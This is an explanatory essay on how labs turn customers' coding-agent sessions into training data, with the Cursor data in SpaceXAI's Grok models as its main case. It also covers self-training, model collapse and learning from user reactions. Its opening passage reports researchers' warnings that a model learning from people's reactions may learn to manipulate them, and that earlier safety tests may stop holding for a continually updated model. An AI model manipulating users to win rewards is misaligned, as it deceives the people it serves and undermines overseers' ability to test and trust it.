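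Lambert doubts that Patel's goal is necessary and also opposes it on safety grounds. He warns in Interconnects against reinforcement learning "when you're part of the environment", because a model that learns directly from people's reactions may learn to manipulate them. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, fears that earlier safety tests may no longer hold for a model that keeps changing. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) makes the same point about alignment methods, many of which assume a single fixed model. These warnings apply most directly to online learning, because a lab that trains a successor on stored traces can test it before release. A company that updates its own model every day would have to repeat its tests daily.

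The last dispute is about who profits. Patel expects the leading lab to pull ahead as it learns from more customers, while the start-ups expect each company to own what its model learns. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that young firms offered custom training at a fifth of OpenAI's price, often at a loss. The two expect the labs to eventually take most of this revenue by building custom models for large companies. A customer could then keep its traces out of the shared model and still pay a lab to train on them.

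## From trace to pre-training data

Most customers have no model of their own, so if they agree to training, their sessions help train the model that a lab sells to everyone. No lab has published its whole procedure for turning those sessions into training text. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI, now part of the rocket maker SpaceX), has described parts of its procedure, and so has its partner Cursor. NVIDIA and the K2 Team have published recipes for some of the other steps, though mostly for data that didn't come from customers. The remaining steps have to be inferred from what a trace contains. The repaired sales report, in which a programmer changed the agent's zero to "no value", is a good example to work through.

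### Collecting the trace

A coding agent has to send the model the user's request, the files it opens and the test results, so a lab can record most of a session by keeping what passes through its servers. In the sales report, this would miss the programmer's correction and the merge, because neither involved the model. Cursor has a much better chance of recording them because it makes the editor. Its *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes data on how both developers and agents work.

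A tool can also collect too much data. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), developers who kept passwords or cloud credentials in their code might have to replace them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a user whose entire home directory was uploaded, including photos and a password manager's database. SpaceXAI stopped the uploads and promised to delete all user data received up to then. Neither account connects the uploads with training, and Grok 4.5 had already been released. If SpaceXAI kept its promise, it also deleted every useful Grok Build session up to mid-July.

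Next, the lab removes the sessions it may not use. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, SpaceXAI says its use of Grok conversations is subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It also told Axios that it never keeps traces from customers with zero-data-retention agreements. Nobody has published how much this filter reduces the value of the training data. Companies with cautious lawyers probably exclude their data more often than hobbyists do, and they tend to have the large, old codebases that are least like public code. If the online shop had opted out, the lab would remove its trace at this step.

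The sales-report trace could easily contain things that no lab should train on. The source file might include a database password, the test might use a real customer's order, and the file paths would probably show the programmer's name. Filters can search for known key formats and long random strings, and a language model can pick out names. The lab then replaces each of these with a placeholder, using the same placeholder every time the same item appears. If a customer becomes "customer 1" in the test data and "customer 2" in the expected result, a test that passed will look as if it should have failed.

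SpaceXAI calls the Cursor data "anonymized" and says its filters "reduce" personal information, but it gives no method or error rate. Small error rates matter at this scale. Suppose a lab collects 100 million sessions, one in a hundred contains a password, and the filter catches 99.9% of those passwords. That leaves 1,000 passwords in the training text. Even with names removed, the shop's pricing rules might identify it to anyone who knows the business.

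### Choosing and rewriting

Labs remove near-duplicates from training text so that the model doesn't spend its training on the same material. A common measure of similarity divides what two documents share by everything they contain between them. Suppose two sessions in the shop's project both open the same 900 lines of code, and each adds 100 lines of its own conversation and edits:

900 ÷ (900 + 100 + 100) ≈ 0.82

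With a cut-off of 0.8, the lab would throw away one of the sessions, although the two conversations have nothing in common. It can avoid this by comparing the conversations separately from the files. Deduplication can also remove useful repetition, which is harder to avoid. If hundreds of programmers correct the same mistake in almost the same words, the repetitions show the lab that the mistake is common and give the model the many examples it needs to learn from. SpaceXAI lists deduplication among the steps it applies to public datasets but doesn't mention it for Cursor's data.

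The lab also wants to select sessions in which the work succeeded. The sales report session would be selected despite its mistake, because all 43 tests passed and the programmer merged the repair. If the agent wrote twelve lines and the programmer changed two, 83% of the agent's code survived, well above the 59% that Baumann and colleagues found in their latest collection. The lab discards sessions that users abandoned, which contain many of the agent's worst failures. Strict selection also favours easy jobs, because agents succeed at them more often. SpaceXAI and Cursor have not said publicly how they chose among customers' sessions.

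Rewriting the trace can preserve the programmer's correction. The simplest way is to insert the programmer's two lines into the agent's edit, so that the trace shows a correct repair on the first attempt. The lab could instead have a model redo the job with the correction as a hint, as Shopify does with its failed conversations. A model could also add the explanation that the programmer never wrote, for example that an average over no orders is undefined.

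That explanation would be a guess. The programmer may have changed the zero only because another program in the shop treats zeros as errors, in which case the invented reason would teach the model a rule that nobody was following. Splicing also removes the record of someone noticing a mistake and fixing it, so a lab that wants its model to recover from errors would have to keep some traces unspliced.

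### What the model learns to predict

The lab then decides which tokens to train on. Suppose the sales-report trace is 20,000 tokens long. The agent wrote 3,000 of them, and the two corrected lines take up 40. If the lab trains on every token, the correction makes up 0.2% of what the model has to predict. If it splices the correction into the agent's edit and masks everything the agent didn't write, the share rises to 1.3%. Masking also did better in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues.

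Masking has a drawback when the files themselves are worth learning from. The shop's code may use a payment library that rarely appears on the public web, and a model that sees the code only as context will learn less about the library. Cursor says its data let Grok 4.5 learn "both from existing software as well as developer-agent interactions". This suggests that the companies trained on at least some of the files' code as well as the agents' turns, but neither has published its masks.

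Each trace becomes a tiny part of a much larger training mixture. Training for long only on coding sessions would make the model worse at other work, so the lab decides how much of the run each source gets and how often to repeat it. Cursor kept the mixture for Grok 4.5 "deliberately broader" than the one for its previous model, a coding specialist, and added scientific problems and research papers, but it didn't give the proportions. If the share for traces is too small, the model may not learn uncommon lessons from them, but increasing it leaves less room for other data.

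The last choice is where in training to put the mixture. Pre-training sequences are so short that the lab would have to cut the sales-report trace into three to five pieces. The request would end up in one piece and the correction in another, so the model could not learn how they were related. Mid-training sequences can easily hold the whole trace. A lab could still put short exchanges into pre-training, or extract the code and treat it like any other text. But mid-training suits whole sessions better, and the Grok developers say they put Cursor's data there.

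### Cursor's data in Grok 4.5

According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Cursor built its earlier Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of code, then moved to reinforcement learning. Cursor didn't disclose what the dataset contained, so it's unclear whether Composer 2.5 is an earlier example of training on customers' traces.

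Cursor gave more detail about Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. It reports using "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering many kinds of interaction between users, codebases and software tools. In a post reproduced on the site Backlist, Musk announced that a foundation model with 1.5 trillion weights had finished training and that "a lot of Cursor data was added in supplementary training". He said fine-tuning was under way and reinforcement learning would begin within days. The size matches Grok 4.5's model family, and the order of events places the data in what other labs call mid-training. The footnote on supplemental training in SpaceXAI's own model card is consistent with this.

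"Trillions" is a startling figure. Two trillion tokens would be slightly more than the K2 Team used for the whole of its mid-training, and at 20,000 tokens a session it would take 100 million sessions to produce them. Cursor doesn't explain how it counted, though, and the total may include text that agents reread at each step. If the sales-report session grew evenly to 20,000 tokens over ten steps, the model would have read

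2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000 = 110,000 tokens,

which is five and a half times the length of the finished trace. Counted this way, two trillion tokens would shrink to about 360 billion tokens of distinct text. The total may also include whole codebases, or several passes over the same data. None of this makes Cursor's figure wrong, but it is a poor guide to how many separate lessons the model received.

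Customers' data may also have entered the main pre-training run. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives a total of more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The company ticked "yes" for training on users' interactions both with its models and with its other products. It mentioned "data from users and contractors" in the same paragraph as pre-training but didn't name Cursor or say at which stage it used the user data. The model card lists public data, internally generated data and other data to which SpaceXAI has the necessary rights as pre-training sources. That last category could include customers' sessions, although nothing published shows that it does.

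### From Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.8

SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.6 in August. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for it again has a footnote on "anonymized Cursor workflow data" in supplemental training and lists pre-training sources separately. Supplemental training ran longer than for Grok 4.5 and used additional text from other models, better engineering data and an improved optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

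In the updated EU summary, published the same day, SpaceXAI instead describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5 and lists the Cursor data under "additional post-training and fine-tuning". The difference matters because only supplemental training would have changed the base model. The most likely explanation is loose wording. The EU form treats Grok 4.6 as a modification of an existing model, and whoever filled it in may have used "fine-tuning" for everything that came after the Grok 4.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* supports the model card. It describes supplemental training as coming first and giving supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning a stronger foundation.

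Grok 4.5 also helped make the training data for its successor, Grok 4.6. Cursor had it regenerate the example sessions for supervised fine-tuning, at different levels of reasoning effort and in different agent programs, and then used models to screen out the bad ones. Neither company says where the tasks came from. If some were customers' requests, a customer's problem could have shaped Grok 4.6 even though none of the original session's text did.

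The public record of the Cursor data ends with Grok 4.7, in September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes the model's gains to a new, larger base and to longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* confirms that the two companies trained the model jointly. Neither announcement mentions Cursor data. Whatever Grok 4.6 learned from that data was in its own weights, so the developers would have had to train the larger base on the data again. They probably did, since they still had the data and Musk had said of the 1.5-trillion-weight model that there was "more to come". But this is an inference, so Grok 4.7 shouldn't count as a documented case.

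Musk talked more about another source, SpaceX's engineering data. In July he announced that this data, except for material under US arms-export rules, would go into the supplementary training of a model with about 2 trillion weights. IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026) reported that people expected this model to be Grok 4.6. It seems to have become Grok 4.7 instead. iProfesional's *Elon Musk anticipa que Grok 4.7 llegará en solo 10 días* (2026) reported that Grok 4.7 had 2.1 trillion weights and SpaceX data in its training. In August, Hong's *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (2026) described Musk asking SpaceX employees to think of themselves as Grok's parents. Engineering documents aren't traces, because they record work that people did without the model. But they take up space that traces could fill in the same stage of training, and SpaceX doesn't need any customer's permission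 to use them.

Grok 4.8 adds little evidence so far. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) mentions extensive changes to the fine-tuning data but not Cursor. According to Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026), the model is supposed to have 2.5 trillion weights, and SpaceXAI had announced neither a release date nor benchmark results by early December.

### Did the Cursor data help?

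Scores rose sharply from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 and again with Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's cards for the two later models contain these results, with small differences where the cards give the same test twice:

| Test | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (repairs to software projects) | 44% | 53–54% | 66% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (hard command-line tasks) | not given | 16% | 26% |
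| CursorBench 3.2 (tasks like those in Cursor) | not given | 67% | 70% |
| GDPval (office work, Elo rating) | 1,085 | 1,526–1,539 | 1,753 |

An Elo rating comes from comparing models' work in pairs. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Given the gap between their ratings, graders would prefer Grok 4.5's office work to Grok 4.3's about 93% of the time.

Too much else changed to credit Cursor's data with this. Grok 4.5 was the first of a new family of models, with a new base. Its reinforcement learning used practice environments that large groups of agents had built from engineers' specifications; Cursor estimates that some would have taken hundreds of engineers months. Either change could explain a large gain. The improvement in office work also suggests causes other than coding sessions. This evidence is not conclusive, because office tasks need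 an agent that can use files and tools, and coding sessions contain many examples of this.

The step from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 is somewhat more informative, because both models belong to the same 1.5-trillion-weight family and both trained on Cursor data. The DeepSWE score rose by about 12 points, which SpaceXAI attributes to a longer supplemental run, added synthetic and engineering data, a better optimizer and new post-training. Evidently these changes can improve a model a lot without any announced increase in customers' traces. But the comparison doesn't isolate Cursor's contribution, because the "high-quality engineering corpora" in the longer run might include more Cursor data, and the earlier Cursor data might have made the later improvements possible.

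Neither company has published a comparison between the model and a copy trained on ordinary code and synthetic sessions instead of the Cursor data. They may have run smaller comparisons privately, and their decision to use Cursor data again for Grok 4.6 suggests they didn't find it harmful. This is fairly weak evidence, since SpaceX had bought Cursor by then and had strong reasons to use and advertise its data.

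The Grok case shows that a lab can put a very large amount of customer data into mid-training and still produce a strong model, even though the half-finished repairs and muddled requests in that data might have damaged the model. How much the data improved the model is unknown.

### Cursor's own code in the training data

CursorBench is nearly useless for measuring Cursor's contribution to Grok 4.5, although it should be the best test because its tasks resemble the work in the traces. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to the release that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase had accidentally been included in the training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, and Cursor couldn't tell how large it was. The company left the benchmark out of the release results, removed the snapshot from the data for future models and began a larger revision of the test.

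Developers usually guard against such accidents by searching the training text for the benchmark's questions and answers, but that search can miss a codebase. Even if the snapshot was older than the repairs that CursorBench requires, a model trained on it would already have learned where things are and how the parts fit together, which is much of the work in an unfamiliar project.

Cursor doesn't explain how the snapshot got into the dataset. Its engineers presumably use their own product, so their sessions may have carried the code in, or someone may have added the repository directly. Either way, Cursor failed to exclude its own code, which it knew better than any customer's and had a strong reason to keep out. Customers who rely on similar filters to catch their passwords have some reason to worry.

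The accident may also have affected Grok 4.6. If SpaceXAI started from the finished Grok 4.5, as its EU summary implies, then deleting the snapshot from the dataset didn't remove what the model had already learned from it. If SpaceXAI went back to the pre-trained model and repeated supplemental training, the advantage would be gone, provided the snapshot had entered at that stage. The Grok 4.6 card compares the two models on CursorBench 3.2, but its notes on the result don't mention the snapshot. The three-point rise is hard to interpret because an inflated score for Grok 4.5 would hide some of the real improvement.

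Grok 4.7 has a different base, and SpaceXAI tested it on the newer CursorBench 4.0, where it scored 46.3% against 40.4% for Grok 4.6. That comparison is probably cleaner, but it combines the effects of the larger base, the longer reinforcement learning and any Cursor data.

### What other labs disclose

SpaceXAI used to reveal much less. The *xAI Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 as part of an index by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company no points for disclosing which of its products supplied usage data for training. In its April 2026 model card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) mentioned "a mix of synthetic and production data", but only for the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Production data come from a live service, so records of use were entering post-training before any Grok model was trained on Cursor's data.

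The other large labs also acknowledge, in more general terms, that they train on user data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists data from users who had opted in, along with web text, third-party data, contractors' work and synthetic text. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists information that users provide. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is a little more specific, listing both data from users of Google's products and their interactions with the model, subject to the company's terms and user controls.

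None of those three cards gives the amount of user data or separates it by training stage. The same wording could describe ten thousand rated chats used in post-training or trillions of tokens of working sessions used to train the base model.

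## What traces add to a new model

Even trillions of tokens of user data help a new model only if they contain something the lab couldn't have produced by running its old model on the lab's own tasks. The lab could have produced much of a trace this way, because the model and the machine generate nearly all of it. The user writes very little, but there is a mathematical reason to think much of the value comes from the user.

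### Why a model's own output cancels out

Suppose a lab samples a large amount of text from a model and then trains the same model on all of it. Let π(y) be the probability the model gives to a text y. Training on y moves the weights along the gradient ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes log π(y) rise fastest. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, proves that these gradients average to zero.

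Whatever the weights are, the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1:

Σ π(y) = 1

The total stays at 1 when the weights change, so its gradient is zero:

Σ ∇π(y) = 0

The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) ÷ π(y). Multiplying both sides by π(y) and putting the result into the sum gives

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = 0

The left side is the average gradient over texts the model itself produces. Training on individual texts would change the weights in different directions, but on average these changes cancel out.

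A small example makes the cancelling easier to see. Suppose 60% of a model's edits to some project are right, and a single number in the model sets the odds of a right edit. With the usual way of turning such a number into a probability, training on a right edit pushes the number up by 0.4 and training on a wrong edit pushes it down by 0.6. For 100 edits, the total is

60 × 0.4 − 40 × 0.6 = 0

Right edits are more common, but each one changes the model less because the model already expected it.

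The expected change is also zero for any fixed context. A customer's private code may be unlike anything in the pre-training data, but if the lab masks the code and trains the same model on all of its own replies, the expected change is still zero. Giving every reply the same reward only multiplies the expected change by a constant, so it stays zero.

The proof covers one small training step on samples drawn from the unchanged model, so it doesn't apply if a lab samples differently. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on its own solutions to about 10,000 programming problems, one per problem, without checking whether any of them worked. When sampling, it flattened the model's probabilities so that less likely tokens came up more often, but excluded the least likely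 ones. The model's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. In a more extreme version, about 62% of the samples contained no code, and the score still rose to 48.1%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that at some points in a program only one token is right, while at others several approaches would work. Their training made the model more reliable at the first kind of point and preserved its variety at the second. This large gain came only from the model's own text, so self-training can help. But it brings out ability the model already had, so the model couldn't have learned from it that the online shop wants "no value" for an empty day. Self-training also needs no customers, so it gives a lab no reason to collect traces.

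### What users' choices add

Users can improve a model without writing a word, by keeping some of its work and throwing the rest away. Suppose they keep 90% of the right edits in the example and 30% of the wrong ones. Of 100 edits, they keep 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so the share of right edits among those kept is

54 ÷ (54 + 12) ≈ 82%

The pushes no longer cancel:

54 × 0.4 − 12 × 0.6 = 14.4

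Users are three times as likely to keep a right edit as a wrong one, so a model that learned to reproduce the kept edits would be right 82% of the time instead of 60%. The odds of a right edit would triple, from 3:2 to 9:2. If a second round worked equally well, the odds would triple again and the model would be right 93% of the time. It probably wouldn't, because the wrong edits that remain after the first round are the ones users find hard to spot.

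A lab can apply the users' judgement at two points, which *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) distinguishes. Filtering uses the judgement to choose which of the model's samples become training data, while reinforcement learning uses it to weight each sample's effect on the model. Both prevent the cancellation, as long as the judgement separates good work from bad.

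The judgement gets less informative when users check less carefully:

| Right edits kept | Wrong edits kept | Edits kept out of 100 | Share of kept edits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 66 | 82% |
| 95% | 60% | 81 | 70% |
| 98% | 90% | 95 | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 60% |

In the last row, users keep everything, so the lab is back to training the model on its own average output. The acceptance rate rises with each row, so a lab that watched only that rate would think its data were improving.

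Some users are probably close to the bottom of the table. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. If users approved 97% of the edits in the example, at most 62% of the approved edits could be right, even if they never rejected a good one. The comparison is loose because most permission requests are for safe, routine commands that deserve approval. But Anthropic thinks users can start approving requests out of habit, and it has made a mode that requires much less manual approval the default on several plans. Clicks on permission requests will therefore become rarer and less useful as training data.

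Whether code survives into a project's saved history is better evidence, but it has the same weakness. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, compared with 56% in sessions where the user and agent both wrote it. The agent may have done better work in those agent-written sessions, or users may have checked it less closely. The saved code had about 3.2 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line, which suggests users checked less closely. These sessions grew from under 20% of the collection in February 2026 to more than half in recent months.

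Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much the quality of the selection matters. They had a model write complete video-game projects, 8.8% of which started without errors. They then trained the model on the projects that did start, and after three rounds the rate was 42.2% on types of game it hadn't trained on. When they instead used a lenient check that accepted 887 of 888 projects, the rate after one round was 8.6%. This is close to what the zero average predicts for a filter that rejects almost nothing.

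In a second experiment, on short programming problems, Zhou and colleagues used the same number of training samples each time and varied the share that was correct. The model scored 20.4% before training and gained 7.4 percentage points when all the samples were correct, 5.4 when three quarters were, and 3.6 when half were. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem, while keeping the training set the same size, made no measurable difference. A lab with plenty of traces can therefore reject any it doubts. The experiment doesn't justify rejecting whole categories of hard work, because they kept the same problems in the training set and removed only spare solutions.

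In these experiments, a game engine and a set of tests did the selecting, with no customers involved. Any lab can run those itself. Users' choices are worth collecting where no program can judge the work, as with the sales report that passed all 43 tests.

### Text that comes from outside the model

The shop programmer also supplied the two lines with the right answer, which selection can't do. The old model might have written "no value" itself in one attempt out of twenty, but its tests would have given the lab no reason to prefer that attempt. The programmer's lines don't come from the model's own distribution, so when the lab trains on them, the average gradient doesn't have to be zero.

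Users rarely correct an agent's code themselves. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users deleted about 30% of the agents' code but overwrote only about 3% of it. Agents rewrote another 8%, usually after users objected. A lab that wants examples of the right answer as well as the mistake will have to get most of them from the agents' second attempts, which users then accepted or rejected.

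Users' requests also come from outside, and they show what people want. In the same sessions, 18% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code and 12% asked for new code. A lab that trained its model only on repairs to public projects would miss much of this work. The wording of the requests is less varied than their number suggests. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions from almost 8,000 people. Within a few sessions, users settled on a small set of phrasings and kept using them for many different tasks. More sessions from the same people would mainly add new tasks, which are harder to invent than new wording.

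The files and tool results in a trace are also new to the model, but the masking experiment showed that new text isn't always worth training on. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes that when a model stops gaining from training on its own output, it needs samples from outside, and only those it handles badly are worth adding. Samples that resemble what it already does well just reinforce existing ability.

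### Passing skill to a new base

A new base model can learn a lot from an old model's ordinary sessions, even if nobody selected or corrected them. The gradients cancel on average only when a model learns from its own text. Training the new model q on text y from the old model π raises log q(y), and the average gradient pushes q towards π until the two agree. This process, called distillation, lets the new model skip much of what the old one had to learn in post-training, but by itself it doesn't tend to take the new model further than the old one.

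Labs don't need customers for this, since they can run the old model on any tasks they like. They can also give the new model much more information than a trace contains. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA distilled two models for a trillion tokens each, with the next-larger model in its previous family as the teacher. For the smaller model, the teacher supplied the probabilities of its 128 most likely next tokens at every position, whereas a stored trace contains only the token that the old model produced there.

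Distillation is more powerful when combined with selection. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that much of the point of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was to generate training data for its successor. Whenever o1 solved a problem, the lab could remove the failed attempts from its reasoning and train the next model on what remained. The new model could then reach the answer directly. Here too, the problem could come from a customer, but the lab could just as easily use one of its own.

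### Model collapse

For a while, many researchers feared that training on model output would make models steadily worse. The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles. They used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next copy on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations made more errors and lost the rarer content of the original text. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval building had turned into a list of jackrabbits. The researchers called this decline model collapse.

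This may seem to conflict with the zero average, but an average says little about what happens to rare things in a limited sample. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions some unusual fact, and each generation trains on 10,000 sentences from the one before. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

Once a fact is lost, no later generation of the model can recover it. Shumailov's team also generated its text by searching for likely continuations, which made rare content disappear faster than ordinary sampling would have. When the team kept 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

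Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that no sensible developer discards all the old data whenever new text arrives. They proved that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's output replaces the earlier data. When the output is added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation. They found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories, and in models that generate images and molecules.

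Labs that train on traces keep earlier data in the mix, as Gerstgrasser's team recommends. For example, 20% of NVIDIA's mid-training mixture is replayed pre-training data. Traces also differ from the text used in the collapse experiments because they contain requests, files and corrections from outside the model. Collapse is therefore a poor argument against using traces, although a model trained on little else could still lose skills that customers rarely ask for.

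Since then, synthetic text has become common in pre-training. Singh says that Arcee AI, where he works, used it at the scale of the whole web for its Trinity Large model, mostly by having models rephrase existing documents. Moonshot did the same for Kimi K2. But the recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 excludes synthetic data and filters other models' output from web text, so its developer either considers such text a risk or thinks it can do without it.

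*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports a good example of what synthetic text can add. NVIDIA used models to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages, which produced about 2.8 trillion tokens. It then trained the larger model on 100 billion tokens, of which 10 billion were natural or synthetic text in Indian languages. Scores on five tests in those languages rose by 5 to 10 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the natural text from that of the translations, but the translations could have helped because they put documents written by people into languages for which the new model had too little training text.

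### Experiments with agent traces

Several groups have added agents' sessions to mid-training and measured the effect after fine-tuning. None of the experiments isolates customers' traces, and most used none at all, but they show how much a new model can gain from this kind of record:

| Experiment | Source of the traces | Test | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFounder, 30 billion weights | Models and the lab's earlier training runs | BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 28.6% | 39.9% |
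| daVinci-Dev, 72 billion weights | Another company's model | SWE-bench Verified | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| daVinci-Dev, 32 billion weights | Another company's model | SWE-bench Verified | 54.1% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion weights | Mostly models; a small part from the search company Perplexity | SWE-bench Verified | 60.5% | 63.5% |

AgentFounder has the largest gain. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab made it by training a Qwen base model on about 300 billion more tokens. The team turned web pages and old search results into questions, and a model wrote a plan and a first tool call for each one without running the tool. Another model rejected plans that were unlikely to find the facts behind the question.

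The researchers also reused sessions that earlier training had discarded. At each step of such a session, a model wrote several alternatives to what the agent had done. The training text listed all the options, the agent's choice and what happened next, and ended with whether the final answer was correct. A lab could treat customers' abandoned sessions in the same way, using the failures as examples of bad decisions. But the evidence that this helps is mixed. In a smaller test of 50 billion tokens, adding the reworked sessions raised the score on Chinese web searches from 37.0% to 40.1%, left the score on English searches at 31.4% and lowered the score on a third test by 2.9 points.

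Su and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three different fine-tuning sets and found average gains of about six points each time, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular set. But the base model they compared against had no additional training, so some of the gain may come from training on 300 billion extra tokens of any reasonable text. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) likewise compares a model with itself before agentic mid-training, and reports an overall improvement of more than 6% from 340 billion tokens.

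*daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports smaller gains from a more demanding comparison. Both versions of the model trained on 68.6 billion tokens made from public pull requests, with the files, discussion and successive edits arranged in the order a developer would meet them. One version also trained on 3.1 billion tokens of sessions in which GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, worked on real projects and ran their tests. Three quarters of these sessions failed. Adding the sessions raised the score by two points at the smaller model size and by only 0.3 at the larger. When the larger model trained on a smaller collection of pull requests, adding the sessions raised its score by 1.3 points.

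Like customer traces, pull requests record human decisions, because people wrote the code and decided what to merge. *daVinci-Dev* estimates that public projects contain about 300 million pull requests, so even a lab without customers has a large supply of these decisions. But most pull requests don't record how an agent reached its answer or what the user objected to.

Singhal and colleagues ran the cleanest test, training two versions of a model for 100 billion tokens each, with the only difference being whether the mixture included traces. Natural data such as projects and pull requests raised the base model's score from 59.7% to 60.5%, and traces added another three points. Traces made a larger difference when the models ran in six agent programs, each with its own tools and instructions. There, the average score was 48.1% for the base model, 49.9% with natural data alone and 59.8% with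 traces. The traces came from more than ten such programs, which may be why the model did better in unfamiliar ones, but the researchers didn't test a version trained on traces from only one.

It is unclear whether Perplexity's contribution came from its users, but it was too small a part of the mixture to explain the result. Most of the traces were sessions by stronger or older models, many of which NVIDIA had rejected for fine-tuning, so their benefit is mostly distillation, with some selection by automatic filters. The documented case that did use customers' sessions on a large scale, the Cursor data in Grok, has no such comparison. These experiments make it plausible that customer traces would help by a few points, or by more with unfamiliar tools, but they don't show that customer traces would help more than generated ones.

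### How much text there is

Labs have plenty of text from use, but most of it is repetition. Malde's estimate, taken as 200 trillion tokens of inference a day, far exceeds the 15.1 trillion tokens in the K2 Team's pre-training collection. Baumann and colleagues found that in sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code, 100 lines of saved code took a median of 2.7 million tokens. If a line of code is about ten tokens long, the models processed 2,700 tokens for every token that a user kept.

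Applying that ratio to all inference gives a crude idea of the useful part:

200 trillion ÷ 2,700 ≈ 74 billion tokens a day

At that rate, users would need almost seven months to accumulate as much saved text as the K2 Team used for pre-training. Models wrote most of the saved text, so its main value for training them would be that users chose to keep it. Users overwrite about one token for every 22 they keep, so their own replacements would come to roughly 3.4 billion tokens a day. These figures come from open-source programmers, and other kinds of work may be less repetitive, so the true amounts could easily be several times larger or smaller.

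Even these reduced amounts are large for mid-training. NVIDIA's trace collection contained 39.4 billion tokens, about as many as users' replacements produce in twelve days. Singhal and colleagues also limited traces to 10–15% of the mixture, because too much material that resembles fine-tuning data can make later reinforcement learning less effective. In a mid-training run of 1.9 trillion tokens, like the K2 Team's, that limit would allow 190 to 285 billion tokens of traces, too few to include Cursor's "trillions".

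Any one lab has only part of the world's traffic and permission to train on only part of that. A lab with a tenth of the traffic and permission to train on a tenth of its sessions would still collect about 34 million tokens of users' replacements a day. At 40 tokens each, the length of the shop programmer's correction, that would be 850,000 corrections a day. Nobody has published how many of these would teach a new model something the other corrections don't.

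## Learning from user reactions and from tasks built on traces

A lab can train a new model on data derived from customers' sessions, such as rewards, rewritten answers and new tasks, instead of on the text of the sessions. These methods are mostly used in post-training, so a lab that replaces its base model may have to repeat much of the work.

### Reactions as rewards

Cursor's loop for its Composer coding models is a well-documented example of learning from rewards. The editor records how users respond to the agent, for instance whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied reply. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns the reactions into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests that includes CursorBench,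 to check for regressions, and releases it.

Jackson and colleagues don't publish the reward formula. Suppose it is simply the share of the agent's lines that the user keeps. In the sales report, the programmer kept ten of the agent's twelve lines, for a reward of 0.83. If similar sessions average 0.60, this one did better than expected by 0.23, an amount called the advantage. The training program then moves the weights in the direction

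0.23 × ∇ log π(y | x)

where y is everything the agent wrote and x is what it had read. This makes every token in y slightly more likely, including the mistaken zero. The programmer's correction lowered the reward, but the session still beat the average.

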